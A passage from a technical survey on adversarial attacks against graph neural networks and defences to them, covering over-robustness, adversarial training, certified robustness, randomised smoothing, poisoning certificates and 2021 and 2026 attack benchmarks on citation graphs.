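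Other measures of the graph have similar gaps. Degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, also depends only on degrees, so swapping suitably matched links leaves it unchanged. The feature-based homophily that Chen and colleagues used to detect injected nodes is more informative, but ordinary edge attacks barely alter it. ℓ₂-weak also barely alters it, because the neighbours ℓ₂-weak chooses have similar features. A test of whether a change preserves the meaning would have to take the neighbours' classes into account.

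### Accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that making an image classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy. The same is true of graphs if robustness means never changing the prediction within a fixed budget. At K = 1, three new links to the other class change the right answer for 47% of nodes, and a model that keeps its predictions despite these links is then wrong about those nodes.

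Gosch and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears once robustness takes the right answer into account. Their objective for a model f is

error(f) + λ · ( λ₁ · deceptions(f) + λ₂ · over-robustness(f) ).

The three terms are the probability of misclassifying a new node, the probability that an attacker can mislead f about it, and the probability that an attacker can change the right answer without changing f's prediction. The theorem is that every model that minimises this sum is Bayes-optimal for any non-negative weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂.

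This follows because the Bayes-optimal classifier minimises each of the three terms. Its error is the lowest possible, and the other two terms are zero because it is also the referee. Any model that disagrees with it on more than a negligible share of graphs has a strictly higher error, which the other terms cannot offset because they are never negative.

The theorem covers a single node that joins a graph in which all other nodes are labelled. It assumes that the referee is Bayes-optimal, that exact ties between classes have probability zero, and that the set of models under consideration includes a Bayes-optimal one. Whether any common GNN satisfies the last condition is an open question. One that takes only features and links as input probably does not, since the referee also uses the labels.

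The term for ordinary error is also necessary. With two classes, a model that always gives the opposite of the referee's answer changes its prediction exactly when the right answer changes, so it has no deceptions and no over-robustness. But its error rate equals the best classifier's accuracy.

The result shows that, in principle, a GNN can gain this kind of robustness without losing accuracy. It gives no method for training such a model, and a real GNN trained on limited data may still lose accuracy as it becomes more robust.

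### From synthetic graphs to real ones

A CSBM has two classes and a simple kind of feature, and once the classes are known, each link is independent of all the others. In a real citation network, some links are much more informative than others. A citation from a close follow-up paper is better evidence of topic than one to a widely used software tool, and any method of judging the right answer on real data would have to weigh them differently. Real degree distributions also have longer tails than a CSBM's. This difference probably matters least, because Gosch and colleagues measured similar over-robustness on their second kind of graph, which has such a tail.

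On real graphs, we can't compute whether new links change the right answer, so the evidence is indirect. Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora-ML, kept the test papers out of the training graph, and linked each test paper to the most similar papers of one other class until the prediction changed. For papers with a single link, the prediction withstood a median of more than ten new links. On CSBM graphs where links matter, changing as many links as a node has is enough, on average, to change the right answer. This suggests that the GCN was over-robust for many papers, and adding label propagation lowered the most extreme values. But if the words of a Cora-ML paper are as informative as the features at K = 5, withstanding nine or ten links could be correct.

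"The right answer" can also mean either a node's actual class or the class that the evidence favours. In the CSBM, each node's class is drawn at random first and the links follow from it, so an attacker who adds links afterwards can change the class that the evidence favours but not the actual class. A fraudster who buys links to honest customers is still a fraudster, and a detector that keeps flagging the account is over-robust by Gosch and colleagues' definition but correct in fact.

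Their own example is the reverse case, in which an attacker takes over an honest user's account and uses it for something else. The new links then reflect a real change in who controls the account, and a model that keeps its old prediction misses it. The two cases can look identical from the graph alone. A designer choosing between them needs to know whether links are easier to forge than features, which varies by application.

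## Adversarial training and proofs of robustness

In *adversarial training*, defenders attack the model while it is learning so that it adjusts its weights to damaged graphs. This is one of the few defences for image classifiers that have held up, but it had little success on graphs before 2023. It also gives no guarantee, since a model that withstands one attack may fail against a better one. A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a given prediction. The first certificates for GNNs appeared in 2019. Most cover only evasion attacks, usually with far smaller budgets than attackers use in experiments.

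### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over Ĝ in B(G) of Σ_i ℓ( f_θ(Ĝ)_i, y_i ).

Here B(G) is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over the labelled nodes i, whose classes are y_i. Finding the worst graph exactly is infeasible, so at each training step the defender runs a short attack on the current model and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting graph. The method aims to make the model withstand changes made after training, so it addresses evasion and not poisoning.

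Xu and colleagues, who introduced the PGD attack, trained GCNs this way in 2019 and reported some gains. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) traced most of those gains to *self-training*, which Xu and colleagues had used alongside adversarial training. In self-training, the defender trains a new model on predicted labels along with the real ones, whereas Metattack uses predicted labels only to measure damage. On Cora, self-training alone gave a GCN most of its extra robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training without self-training could make the GCN less robust.

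Self-training did so well because of a flaw in the tests. In the transductive setting, the model sees the clean test nodes and their links during training, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. A defender could store the clean graph and always run the model on that copy, ignoring any later changes. Gosch and colleagues proved that this trick gives perfect robustness without reducing accuracy, and even optimally solves the min-max problem for the test nodes. It would be useless in practice because it would also ignore genuine changes. Self-training leaks the same information less obviously, since the predicted labels come from the clean graph.

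Training can produce this solution in a real network. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN on Cora using predicted labels and an attack that could change as many edges as the graph contains. Its accuracy then stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had memorised which features went with which predicted label and had stopped using the links. The eight earlier works they list on adversarial training for GNNs all used the transductive setting. Poisoning tests avoid this problem because the defender never sees the clean graph.

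### Learning how far to trust the links

For a fairer test, Gosch and colleagues kept the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation. They also changed the model. In a GCN, the matrix Â fixes how neighbours' representations mix, so training has little scope to reduce the influence of suspicious links. GPR-GNN computes

softmax( Σ_k γ_k Â^k H ), with k from 0 to 10,

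where H contains each node's class scores from its own features and Â^k spreads them over k steps. Training sets the weights γ_k as well as the network that produces H. If only γ_0 differs from zero, the model ignores the links, and larger weights on the other terms give distant nodes more influence. APPNP has the same form, but its designers fixed the γ_k in advance.

A model that can learn how much to use the graph's links can also learn to use them too little. PR-BCD limits only the total number of changes, so it can replace all of a node's neighbours. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPR-GNN against PR-BCD on a small social network, the model learned to ignore the links almost entirely.

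They therefore added a limit for each node, in an attack they named LR-BCD. It differs from PR-BCD only in the projection, which sorts the fractional changes from largest to smallest and accepts each one if the total budget and the budgets of both its end nodes have room. Sorting a block of b pairs takes on the order of b log b time, so the attack still scales to large graphs.

In most experiments a node's limit was half its degree, rounded down. This prevents most of the changes of meaning that Gosch, Sturm and colleagues found with larger budgets. But a node with one link has a limit of zero, so the attacker cannot change its links. Such nodes are the easiest to get misclassified, and attackers most often attach fake edges to them, so the rule excludes some of the most harmful attacks along with the unreasonable ones.

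The table gives accuracy on Citeseer in per cent. The budgets are 10% and 25% of half the total degree of the test nodes. Soft Median is the GNN with a robust averaging rule from Geisler and colleagues.

| Model | Attack in training | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 72.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
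| Soft Median | none | 72.9 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPR-GNN | none | 74.2 | 58.9 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPR-GNN | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPR-GNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 69.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training helped the GCN, but not enough to match Soft Median. It helped GPR-GNN much more, and each version did better against the attack it had trained on. The results are averages over three random splits, with standard errors of roughly two to five points at the larger budget.

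Citeseer is an easy test because its links add little information to the words in its papers, so a model can become robust by ignoring the links and lose little accuracy. The results on Cora-ML are better evidence. GPR-GNN trained with LR-BCD had a clean accuracy of 83.3%, which a 25% LR-BCD attack lowered to 74.4%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a standard GCN from 82.5% to 48.5%. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, the adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 33.8% under attack, compared with 15.8% for the GCN, but its clean accuracy was four percentage points lower than the GCN's.

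Training on ogbn-arxiv needed less than 20 GB of memory and about ten seconds per pass. The attacker needed about twice as many edge changes to push the accuracy of the model trained with a 10% budget below that of a network that ignores the graph's edges.

### Enclosing the true robustness

Nobody can check every possible graph within a given budget, but attacks and certificates can bound the share of nodes that are robust. An attack shows that some nodes are not robust by finding a harmful change, so the share it fails to mislead is an upper bound. A certificate proves that no harmful change exists for certain other nodes, and the share it covers is a lower bound.

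Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the share of nodes for which a GCN is robust to an attacker who can flip 12 feature entries. On Cora-ML, they certified 54% of the nodes and found successful attacks on about a quarter, so the robust share is between 54% and about 75%. On Citeseer, they certified 17% and found successful attacks on about two thirds, so the share is between 17% and about 33%. Across three citation graphs and all the budgets they tried, at most 30% of the nodes were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

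To certify a node, one has to show that its *worst-case margin* is positive:

m* = min over G̃ in B(G) of ( score of the predicted class − score of a rival class ), for every rival.

Computing m* exactly is usually too hard. A common workaround is to let the attacker choose from a larger but simpler set that includes every permitted graph. The minimum over this set cannot be higher than m*, so if it is positive, m* is positive too. If it is negative, the node stays undecided, because the real attacker may not be able to make the change that produced it.

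A certificate guarantees only that a node's prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. *Certified accuracy* therefore counts only the nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

### Relaxing the network: certificates for feature changes

Zügner and Günnemann's certificate covers GCNs with fixed weights. The attacker can flip 0/1 node features, at most q at any one node and Q in total, but can't change the edges. For a two-layer GCN and a target node t, the certificate works as follows.

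1. Cut out the nodes within two links of t.
2. For every hidden unit, compute the lowest and highest input, R and S, that the attacker can cause. The highest comes from ranking the possible flips by how much they raise the input, respecting the limit of q per node, and adding up the Q largest.
3. If R and S are both positive, ReLU passes the input on unchanged. If both are negative, the output is zero. Neither case needs an approximation.
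4. If R is negative and S positive, let the output take any value in a triangle: at least zero, at least the input, and at most S · (input − R)/(S − R).
5. Let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and minimise the margin over features and hidden outputs together.

For a unit with R = −1 and S = 3, an input of 1 gives an actual output of 1, but step 4 allows anything up to 3 · 2/4 = 1.5. The relaxed attacker can use such impossible values to lower the margin, which is why some robust nodes remain uncertified. Allowing fractional features in step 5 gives the attacker no advantage, because Zügner and Günnemann proved that the minimum occurs at features of exactly 0 or 1.

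All the conditions are linear, so step 5 is a linear program. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the minimum of the original, so the defender doesn't need to solve either problem exactly. A standard formula for the dual variables takes about as much computation as running the GCN once per class, and on Cora-ML it lowered the average certified budget by only 0.54 flips compared with optimising them. The dual solution also indicates which features a worst-case attacker would flip. Applying those flips to the input of the real GCN gives the attacks in the bounds above.

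The same lower bound can guide training. Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty for any node whose guaranteed margin falls below a chosen value, and they required a smaller margin for unlabelled nodes because their predicted classes may be wrong. The table compares this method with ordinary training.

| Graph and training | Average certified flips | Nodes certified for 12 flips | Accuracy, unlabelled nodes |
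|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, ordinary | 6.8 | 17% | 67% |
| Citeseer, robust | 18.5 | 76% | 68% |
| Cora-ML, ordinary | 16.4 | 54% | 83% |
| Cora-ML, robust | 35.6 | 91% | 83% |
| PubMed, ordinary | 5.8 | 15% | 86% |
| PubMed, robust | 47.6 | 63% | 86% |

The gains are large and do not reduce accuracy. But the unlabelled nodes were present in training, so the guarantees hold for this graph and do not show how robust the model would be on new nodes. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate to attacks in which adding a feature is weighted differently from removing one. It also notes that the relaxation is always at least as strong as interval bound propagation, a simpler method that passes a range of values through the network layer by layer.

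### A random walk with rewards: certificates for edge changes

Edges are harder to handle because they change the matrix that mixes the nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, got around this by certifying models in which the graph enters only through personalised PageRank. Their main example, π-PPNP, computes scores H from each node's own features and then averages them, so that the margin of t is

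Σ_v π_t(v) · ( H_v,true − H_v,rival ).

Here π_t(v) is the personalised PageRank of v for a walk that follows a link with probability α and otherwise restarts at t. Label propagation and a similar method for features also fit this form, but a GCN does not.

The scores H do not depend on the edges, so the attacker's problem becomes one of steering a walk. Give the walk a reward r_v = H_v,rival − H_v,true whenever it visits v. The attacker wants to arrange the links so that the walk collects as much reward as possible. Problems of this kind, in which someone chooses an action at every state to maximise a long-run reward, are *Markov decision processes*, and a method named *policy iteration* solves them:

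1. Start with any permitted set of changes.
2. Compute a value x_v for each node, which is r_v plus α times the average value of the nodes it links to.
3. At each node, look for links whose change would raise that average. Adding a link helps if its end has an above-average value, and removing one helps if its end has a below-average value. Select the best changes, up to the node's budget b_v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing.

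Suppose a node links to two others with values 0.2 and 0.4, for an average of 0.3. Adding a link to a node with value 0.9 raises the average to 0.5, while removing the link to the 0.2 node raises it only to 0.4. An attacker who wants to raise the average as much as possible with one change therefore adds the link.

If only these per-node budgets apply, the method finds the true worst case, so the two bounds are equal and no node is undecided. For a given pair of true and rival classes, the same changed graph is the worst one for every target, because step 3 does not depend on where the walk starts. The method therefore needs only one run per pair, or 42 runs for the seven classes in Cora-ML. With 10,000 changeable links, a run took a few seconds.

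Adding a total budget makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann relaxed it to a linear program, which again gives a lower bound and leaves some nodes undecided. This version is slow to compute. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) tried it on 50 nodes of Cora-ML and compared the methods only on deletions, because certifying additions took more than 12 hours.

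In the 2019 experiments, the attacker could change up to max(d − 11 + s, 0) of the outgoing links of a node of degree d, where s is the strength of the attack. At s = 5, the attacker could change links only at nodes with more than six links, which excludes most nodes in a citation network. At s = 10, the limit was d − 1, close to the budgets of local attacks. Training against the worst-case margin at that strength increased the number of certified nodes by around 13% and raised the F1 score on Citeseer from 0.70 to 0.72. Lowering α, which keeps the walk closer to the target, also increased robustness and reduced accuracy by at most half a point.

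### Voting over random graphs

*Randomised smoothing* works for any GNN because it uses only the model's outputs. The defender makes many random versions of the graph, runs the model on each, and takes the class it predicts most often. Altering a few edges of the original graph has only a small effect on the probability of each random version, so an attacker who does this cannot change the result if the majority is large enough.

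Earlier versions of the method flipped every 0/1 entry with the same probability. Bojchevski and colleagues calculated that even a 1% probability would give each node in Cora-ML about 28 random links on top of its six real ones. They therefore used separate probabilities, p₋ for deleting an existing edge and p₊ for adding a missing one.

Take p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, and suppose the attacker deletes one edge. In random versions of the clean graph, this edge is present 40% of the time and absent 60%. In versions of the attacked graph, it is present 1% of the time and absent 99%. Let p be the share of votes for the predicted class on the clean graph. The defender has to assume the worst about which random graphs supplied those votes. In the worst case, all the graphs that contain the edge voted for the class. They supplied 0.4 of the votes before the attack but supply only 0.01 after it. The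 other p − 0.4 came from graphs without the edge, which become more common by a factor of 0.99/0.6. The class therefore keeps at least

0.01 + ( p − 0.4 ) · 0.99/0.6

of the votes. This exceeds one half if p is above 0.697, so a 70% majority certifies the prediction against any single deletion, anywhere in the graph.

If the attacker adds an edge, the random versions of the clean graph lack it 99% of the time, and those of the attacked graph lack it 60% of the time. In the worst case, all the votes came from graphs without the edge, and the class keeps only p · 0.6/0.99. The majority must then exceed 82.5%. The same calculation gives the vote shares needed for more changes:

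| Edges changed | Deletions only | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 99.95% |

With a 1% probability for both random additions and random deletions, certifying a prediction against even one changed edge would require a 99.5% majority. Raising the deletion probability p₋ makes it much easier to certify against deletions. But the addition probability p₊ has to stay small to preserve the graph, so it remains hard to certify against additions, which most attackers use.

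For r changes, the calculation groups the random graphs into only r + 1 classes, however large the graph is. Estimating p takes nearly all the computing time. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million random graphs and used a cautious estimate of p, so that each certificate holds with 99% probability. This took under 25 minutes for all the test nodes in Cora-ML.

Separate probabilities helped most clearly for features. A smoothed GCN on Cora-ML withstood on average 10.0 deleted and 3.4 added feature entries with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, compared with 2.0 of either with a single probability of 0.1. For edges, Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of their three GNNs was really robust. Their results for deletions were much better when the random graphs only lost edges. Such a certificate is also useful when an attacker has already added a few edges, because the original graph is then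 a few deletions away and the certificate covers it.

Smoothing certifies only the vote, so its users must deploy the vote instead of the single model underneath. It also uses only the model's outputs. Compared with Zügner and Günnemann's certificate for features, it did slightly better on deletions and worse on additions. It certified many more nodes than the PageRank method when the attacker could only delete edges. However, both comparisons are between a smoothed model and an ordinary one.

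### How much the proofs leave open

Gosch and colleagues also measured the certified accuracy of their adversarially trained models, using smoothing with the probabilities from the example. On Citeseer, a standard GCN had a certified accuracy of 1.7% for three added edges. GPR-GNN trained with LR-BCD reached 69.1% for three added edges and 69.8% for five deleted edges. Both figures are higher than the same model's 65.3% accuracy after a 10% PR-BCD attack, which might suggest that provable accuracy is now as high as accuracy measured under attack.

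The certificates cover only three or five changes, far fewer than the roughly 40 that a 10% budget allows on about 200 test nodes. The noise level is also a problem, because with p₊ = 0.01, each Citeseer node gets about 20 random links and keeps, on average, between one and two real ones. The standard GCN classified only 38.3% of the nodes correctly under this noise without an attack. A model that still gets 72.3% right must be relying mostly on the words, so a few changed links would hardly affect it. The high certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can both use the links and be provably robust.

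### One changed graph for all nodes

Certifying nodes one at a time also overstates the damage a global attack can do. It assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against each node separately, changing the graph differently each time, when a real attacker must choose one changed graph for all the nodes.

Suppose 100 nodes lie so far apart that no change to the graph affects more than one of them, and each node's prediction is certified to withstand any two changes. An attacker who can make 30 changes could alter any given prediction, so the certificates guarantee nothing when considered separately. But altering a prediction takes at least three changes, so the attacker can alter at most ten. At least 90 predictions are therefore safe, though the proof does not identify which ones.

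In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2021), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues turned this argument into a *collective certificate*. The method takes any existing certificates for single nodes and a list of the places where a change can affect each node. It then looks for the division of the budget that could mislead the most nodes, counting a node as misled once the changes that can affect it exceed the number it is certified to withstand. This is an integer program, and relaxing it to a linear program gives a safe upper bound on the number of misled nodes. On Citeseer, the average number of feature changes they could certify rose from 7 to 351.

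The gain is larger when the nodes' neighbourhoods overlap less. It is greatest for GNNs with few layers on sparse graphs, and much smaller for a model in which every node influences every other. Added edges also weaken the argument, because a new edge can let distant nodes influence a target.

### Certificates against poisoning

All these certificates assume fixed weights, so they do not apply to Metattack, which does most of its damage by changing what the model learns. A proof of robustness to poisoning has to cover every model that training could produce from any permitted version of the data.

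Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues found a way to do this for very wide networks in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024). As the hidden layers get wider, training increasingly resembles a simpler method that compares nodes using a fixed function, the *neural tangent kernel*. The kernel K(t, i) measures how much a training step on node i would move the prediction for node t. With a suitable loss, the trained network then acts as a support vector machine, whose output for two classes labelled +1 and −1 is

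f(t) = Σ_i a_i y_i K(t, i).

The sum runs over the labelled nodes, and training sets the weights a_i, which lie between 0 and a limit C. The weight a_i is 0 if node i is on the correct side with y_i f(i) above 1, and C if y_i f(i) is below 1. It can lie in between only if y_i f(i) is exactly 1. These rules describe the trained model completely, so they can replace the inner training problem in the bilevel formula for poisoning. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which binary variables select the case for each labelled node.

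The 2024 certificate covers changes to node features, including backdoors, in which the attacker also alters the test node. Feature changes alter the kernel, so the method bounds the kernel's entries, which leaves some robust nodes uncertified. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2025), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues applied the same idea to an attacker who flips training labels. Label flips leave the kernel fixed, so the program gives an exact answer for the infinitely wide network. Unexpectedly, robustness stopped falling over a middle range of attack budgets on every graph and model they examined.

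The main difficulty is the number of cases. Three cases per labelled node give about 59,000 combinations for ten labelled nodes and more than 10⁶⁶ for the 140 in the usual Cora split. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the method still works best on small problems. Neither certificate covers changes to edges.

A cruder approach does cover them. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks with Arbitrary Perturbations*, Jiate Li and colleagues (2025) divide the graph into parts, train a separate GNN on each and let the models vote. If a fixed rule assigns every possible edge to one part, adding or deleting an edge can change only one model's vote. With 60 models and a vote of 45 to 15, an attacker needs at least 15 edge changes to remove the majority, even if the changes happen before training. The guarantee is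 certain, unlike smoothing's, and holds for any GNN. But splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 60 models leaves each with about 133 edges for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes in each part have no edges and the models have to classify them by their features.

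## What standardised tests show about attack strength

Robustness proofs cover only small budgets, so most of what researchers know about attack strength comes from running attacks and counting errors. Researchers have usually set their own rules for these tests, and the error count depends heavily on the rules. Two benchmarks, from 2021 and 2026, each ran many attacks through the same tests. In the 2026 benchmark, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 30% of its targets in Cora by changing one edge per target. In the 2018 experiments, which allowed a much larger budget, it made the GCN misclassify almost every target.

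### Why published scores do not compare

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the original tests of Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, FGA (fast gradient attack) and GOttack. FGA flips the edge with the most promising gradient. GOttack, a 2025 method, scores edges much as Nettack does but considers only candidates with a particular structural role in the graph.

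Few of these tests can be repeated exactly. The Nettack and PGD results are averages over five random splits into training and test nodes, but the splits were not published, and FGA's evaluation code was never released. Several tests also used victim models with settings fixed in advance, whereas anyone deploying a GNN would first tune it on validation data. A tuned model may be easier or harder to attack.

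Measured attack strength also depends on which nodes are targeted. The PR-BCD and GOttack tests used Nettack's mix of confidently classified, borderline and random nodes, while the FGA and SGA tests drew targets at random. Neither approach ensures that the targets include nodes with many links, which are the hardest to attack. Most early attacks were also tested only on graphs with fewer than 5,000 nodes, where such nodes are rare.

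### The 2021 benchmark

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) set the same rules for five graphs of 2,680 to 659,574 nodes. The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the model, and acts only after training. The test nodes are absent during training, so a defender cannot memorise the clean graph.

The Graph Robustness Benchmark ranks each graph's nodes by degree, drops the top and bottom 5%, and divides the rest into three equal groups. It labels test nodes from the low-degree group "easy" to attack and those from the high-degree group "hard". The results on its largest graph, a citation network, support these labels. The node injection attack TDGIA lowered a plain GAT's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% on the easy nodes, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the hard nodes.

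An attack's score is a weighted average of the defences' accuracies under that attack. The accuracies are sorted from highest to lowest, and the one in place i gets a weight proportional to 1/i². With ten defences, the most accurate one gets 65% of the weight, so an attack gains little by doing severe damage to the weak ones. Two general techniques, adversarial training and layer normalisation (which rescales each node's representation), did better than the specialised defences. TDGIA lowered the accuracy of a GAT with adversarial training by only 0.2 percentage points over all the test nodes.

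The benchmark omits much of what the attack literature had studied, including poisoning, attacks on single chosen nodes, and comparisons of homophilous with heterophilous graphs. Its twelve attacks include neither Nettack nor Metattack.

### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues filled these gaps for attacks on single nodes, but not for global poisoning attacks such as Metattack. They used three homophilous citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel) and the larger ogbn-arxiv. They tested four ordinary GNNs and nine defended ones against the six attacks above and a deliberately simple attack of their own, L1D-RND.

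For most graphs the procedure was as follows:

1. Make five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. For each split, try every combination of settings for the victim and keep the one with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph. For a GCN there were 2,187 combinations.
3. Train the victim and pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten at random.
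4. Attack each target separately, changing one to five edges. Check the prediction of the trained model (evasion), then retrain on the changed graph and check again (poisoning).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 three times per split.

Each reported rate therefore summarises 750 attacks. The study took 453,461 runs by the team's count, 78% of them for tuning. The attackers also tuned their surrogates, but had no access to the victim model.

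The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Cora, 1 edge, evasion | Cora, 1 edge, poisoning | Cora, 5 edges, poisoning | Squirrel, 1 edge, evasion | Chameleon, 1 edge, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 63.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 58.5 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
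| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 34.7 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

On Cora, the six optimised attacks are hard to tell apart. With one edge in the evasion test, the best and worst differ by less than six percentage points, and the standard deviations are around four points.

On the homophilous graphs, Nettack still came first among the seven attacks eight years after its publication, with a mean rank of 1.64 across the four ordinary GNNs and all budgets. FGA was second with 3.10. PR-BCD did best against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer but lost its lead against other models, probably because its surrogate was also a GCN. GraphSAGE was the hardest of the four GNNs to mislead, which fits the finding of Zhu, Jin and colleagues that it helps to treat a node's own features separately from its neighbours'.

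With one edge, Nettack's average rate on these graphs was 27.8% in evasion and 32.5% in poisoning. Some of the difference may not come from the attack, because a fifth of the targets have the lowest margins in the test set, and retraining alone could change the predicted class of a few of them.

### Well-connected nodes are hard to mislead

In the poisoning tests on the homophilous graphs, the undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, depending on the attack and the graph. The next table shows how the misclassification rate fell as degree rose in the evasion tests under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, averaged over the four models.

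| Links of the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, % misclassified | 88 | 79 | 61 | 50 | 31 | 47 | 6 |
| Citeseer, % misclassified | 84 | 71 | 47 | 26 | 35 | 19 | 0 |

The bumps at ten and twelve links have very large standard deviations, so they may be noise. Attacks on features showed the same pattern, causing the models to misclassify 95% of low-degree targets and 12% of high-degree ones.

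The 2018 Nettack experiments found hardly any such difference because their budget grew with the target's degree. A fixed budget models an attacker who can add a handful of fake links whoever the target is. But that budget is large for a paper with one citation, where several new links can change the correct label as well as the prediction. The one-edge results are therefore the safest to treat as real errors.

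Ngo and colleagues also repeated their tests without using degree to choose targets. Using degree lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15.0 on PubMed. They conclude that earlier evaluations overstated both the power of the attacks and the fragility of GNNs. That seems right for networks where most nodes have many links. But their own targets are not representative either, since they picked 40 of the 50 for being extreme in some way. In a sparse citation network, a typical node has few links and is easier to mislead than the high-degree targets.

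### What tuning the victim changes

Tuning the victim and surrogate models changed the success rates by between −16.4 and +19.1 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. That average is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst optimised attacks on Cora with one edge. Two papers with differently tuned victims could easily disagree about which attack is stronger.

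Whether tuning makes a model more or less vulnerable depends on the graph. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer. With GIN, a GNN that normally adds up the features of each node's neighbours, tuning changed SGA's success in poisoning by an average of 15.3 points. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made the victim model more robust, especially GraphSAGE. The tuning aimed only at clean accuracy, so there was no particular reason for it to help or hurt robustness.

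Weak attacks can profit from a badly configured victim. L1D-RND lost 9.2 points on average against GIN and GraphSAGE once the models were tuned.

### A baseline that barely looks at the model

L1D-RND uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change to a target, it adds or removes an edge with equal probability.

- To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and picks the one with the most links.
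- To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. The score is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and of everything linked to it.

If the features are zeros and ones for words, the influence score counts the words in all those papers, so it also tends to favour well-connected neighbours. The attack is less random than its name suggests, and it beat random changes in 84% of the settings tested.

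An ordinary GCN gives little weight to a link to a hub, so attaching a target to one is a poor way to fool it. L1D-RND accordingly came last or nearly last against most undefended models on the homophilous graphs.

The attack did far better against defended models, with the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests on these graphs. It was strongest against GRAND, a defence that trains a model to give the same prediction for randomly altered copies of the data, and had the highest success rate in 26 of those 30 tests. In the evasion test on Cora with one edge changed, it made GRAND misclassify 34% of the targets, while no other attack exceeded 15%.

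Ngo and colleagues suggest that hubs bring in messages from many other nodes, and that defences tuned to resist optimised attacks may be unprepared for crude ones. A version that only added edges often did better than the full attack, which supports the explanation about hubs. The result is better evidence about these defences than about the attacks. Nettack still ranked first on average over eight of the defences, but a defence that resists Nettack is not generally robust if it fails against a simple attack based on random choice and node degree.

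The baseline is also very fast. It took 1.8 seconds to attack 50 targets on PubMed with one edge, while Nettack took 424 seconds and PGD took more than an hour.

### Only three attacks finished on ogbn-arxiv

The benchmark allowed 120 hours for each model selection or attack on a split. On ogbn-arxiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND could complete the tests, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a value for every pair of nodes. Nettack took about 21 minutes to change one edge for one target.

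SGA was the strongest of the three attacks at every budget. In evasion attacks with a budget of one edge, it misled the GCN on about 37% of the targets, compared with 23% for PR-BCD and 16% for L1D-RND. With five edges, the figures were 59%, 39% and 37%, so PR-BCD's lead over L1D-RND, the simple baseline, shrank from about seven percentage points to two.

This reverses the order that Geisler and colleagues found on the same graph in 2021. In their test, PR-BCD used the victim model's own weights, whereas here it used a surrogate model. The budgets and targets also differed, so access to the weights may not explain the whole reversal. The 2026 figures also come from a single split and 150 attacks per cell.

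### Why GNNGuard looks strong here

GNNGuard, which removes or weakens edges between nodes with dissimilar features, was the best defence on the homophilous graphs. When attackers changed one edge, it misclassified an average of 5.0% of the targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues had earlier found that GNNGuard and six other defences lost much of their reported robustness when attacks were designed specifically against them.

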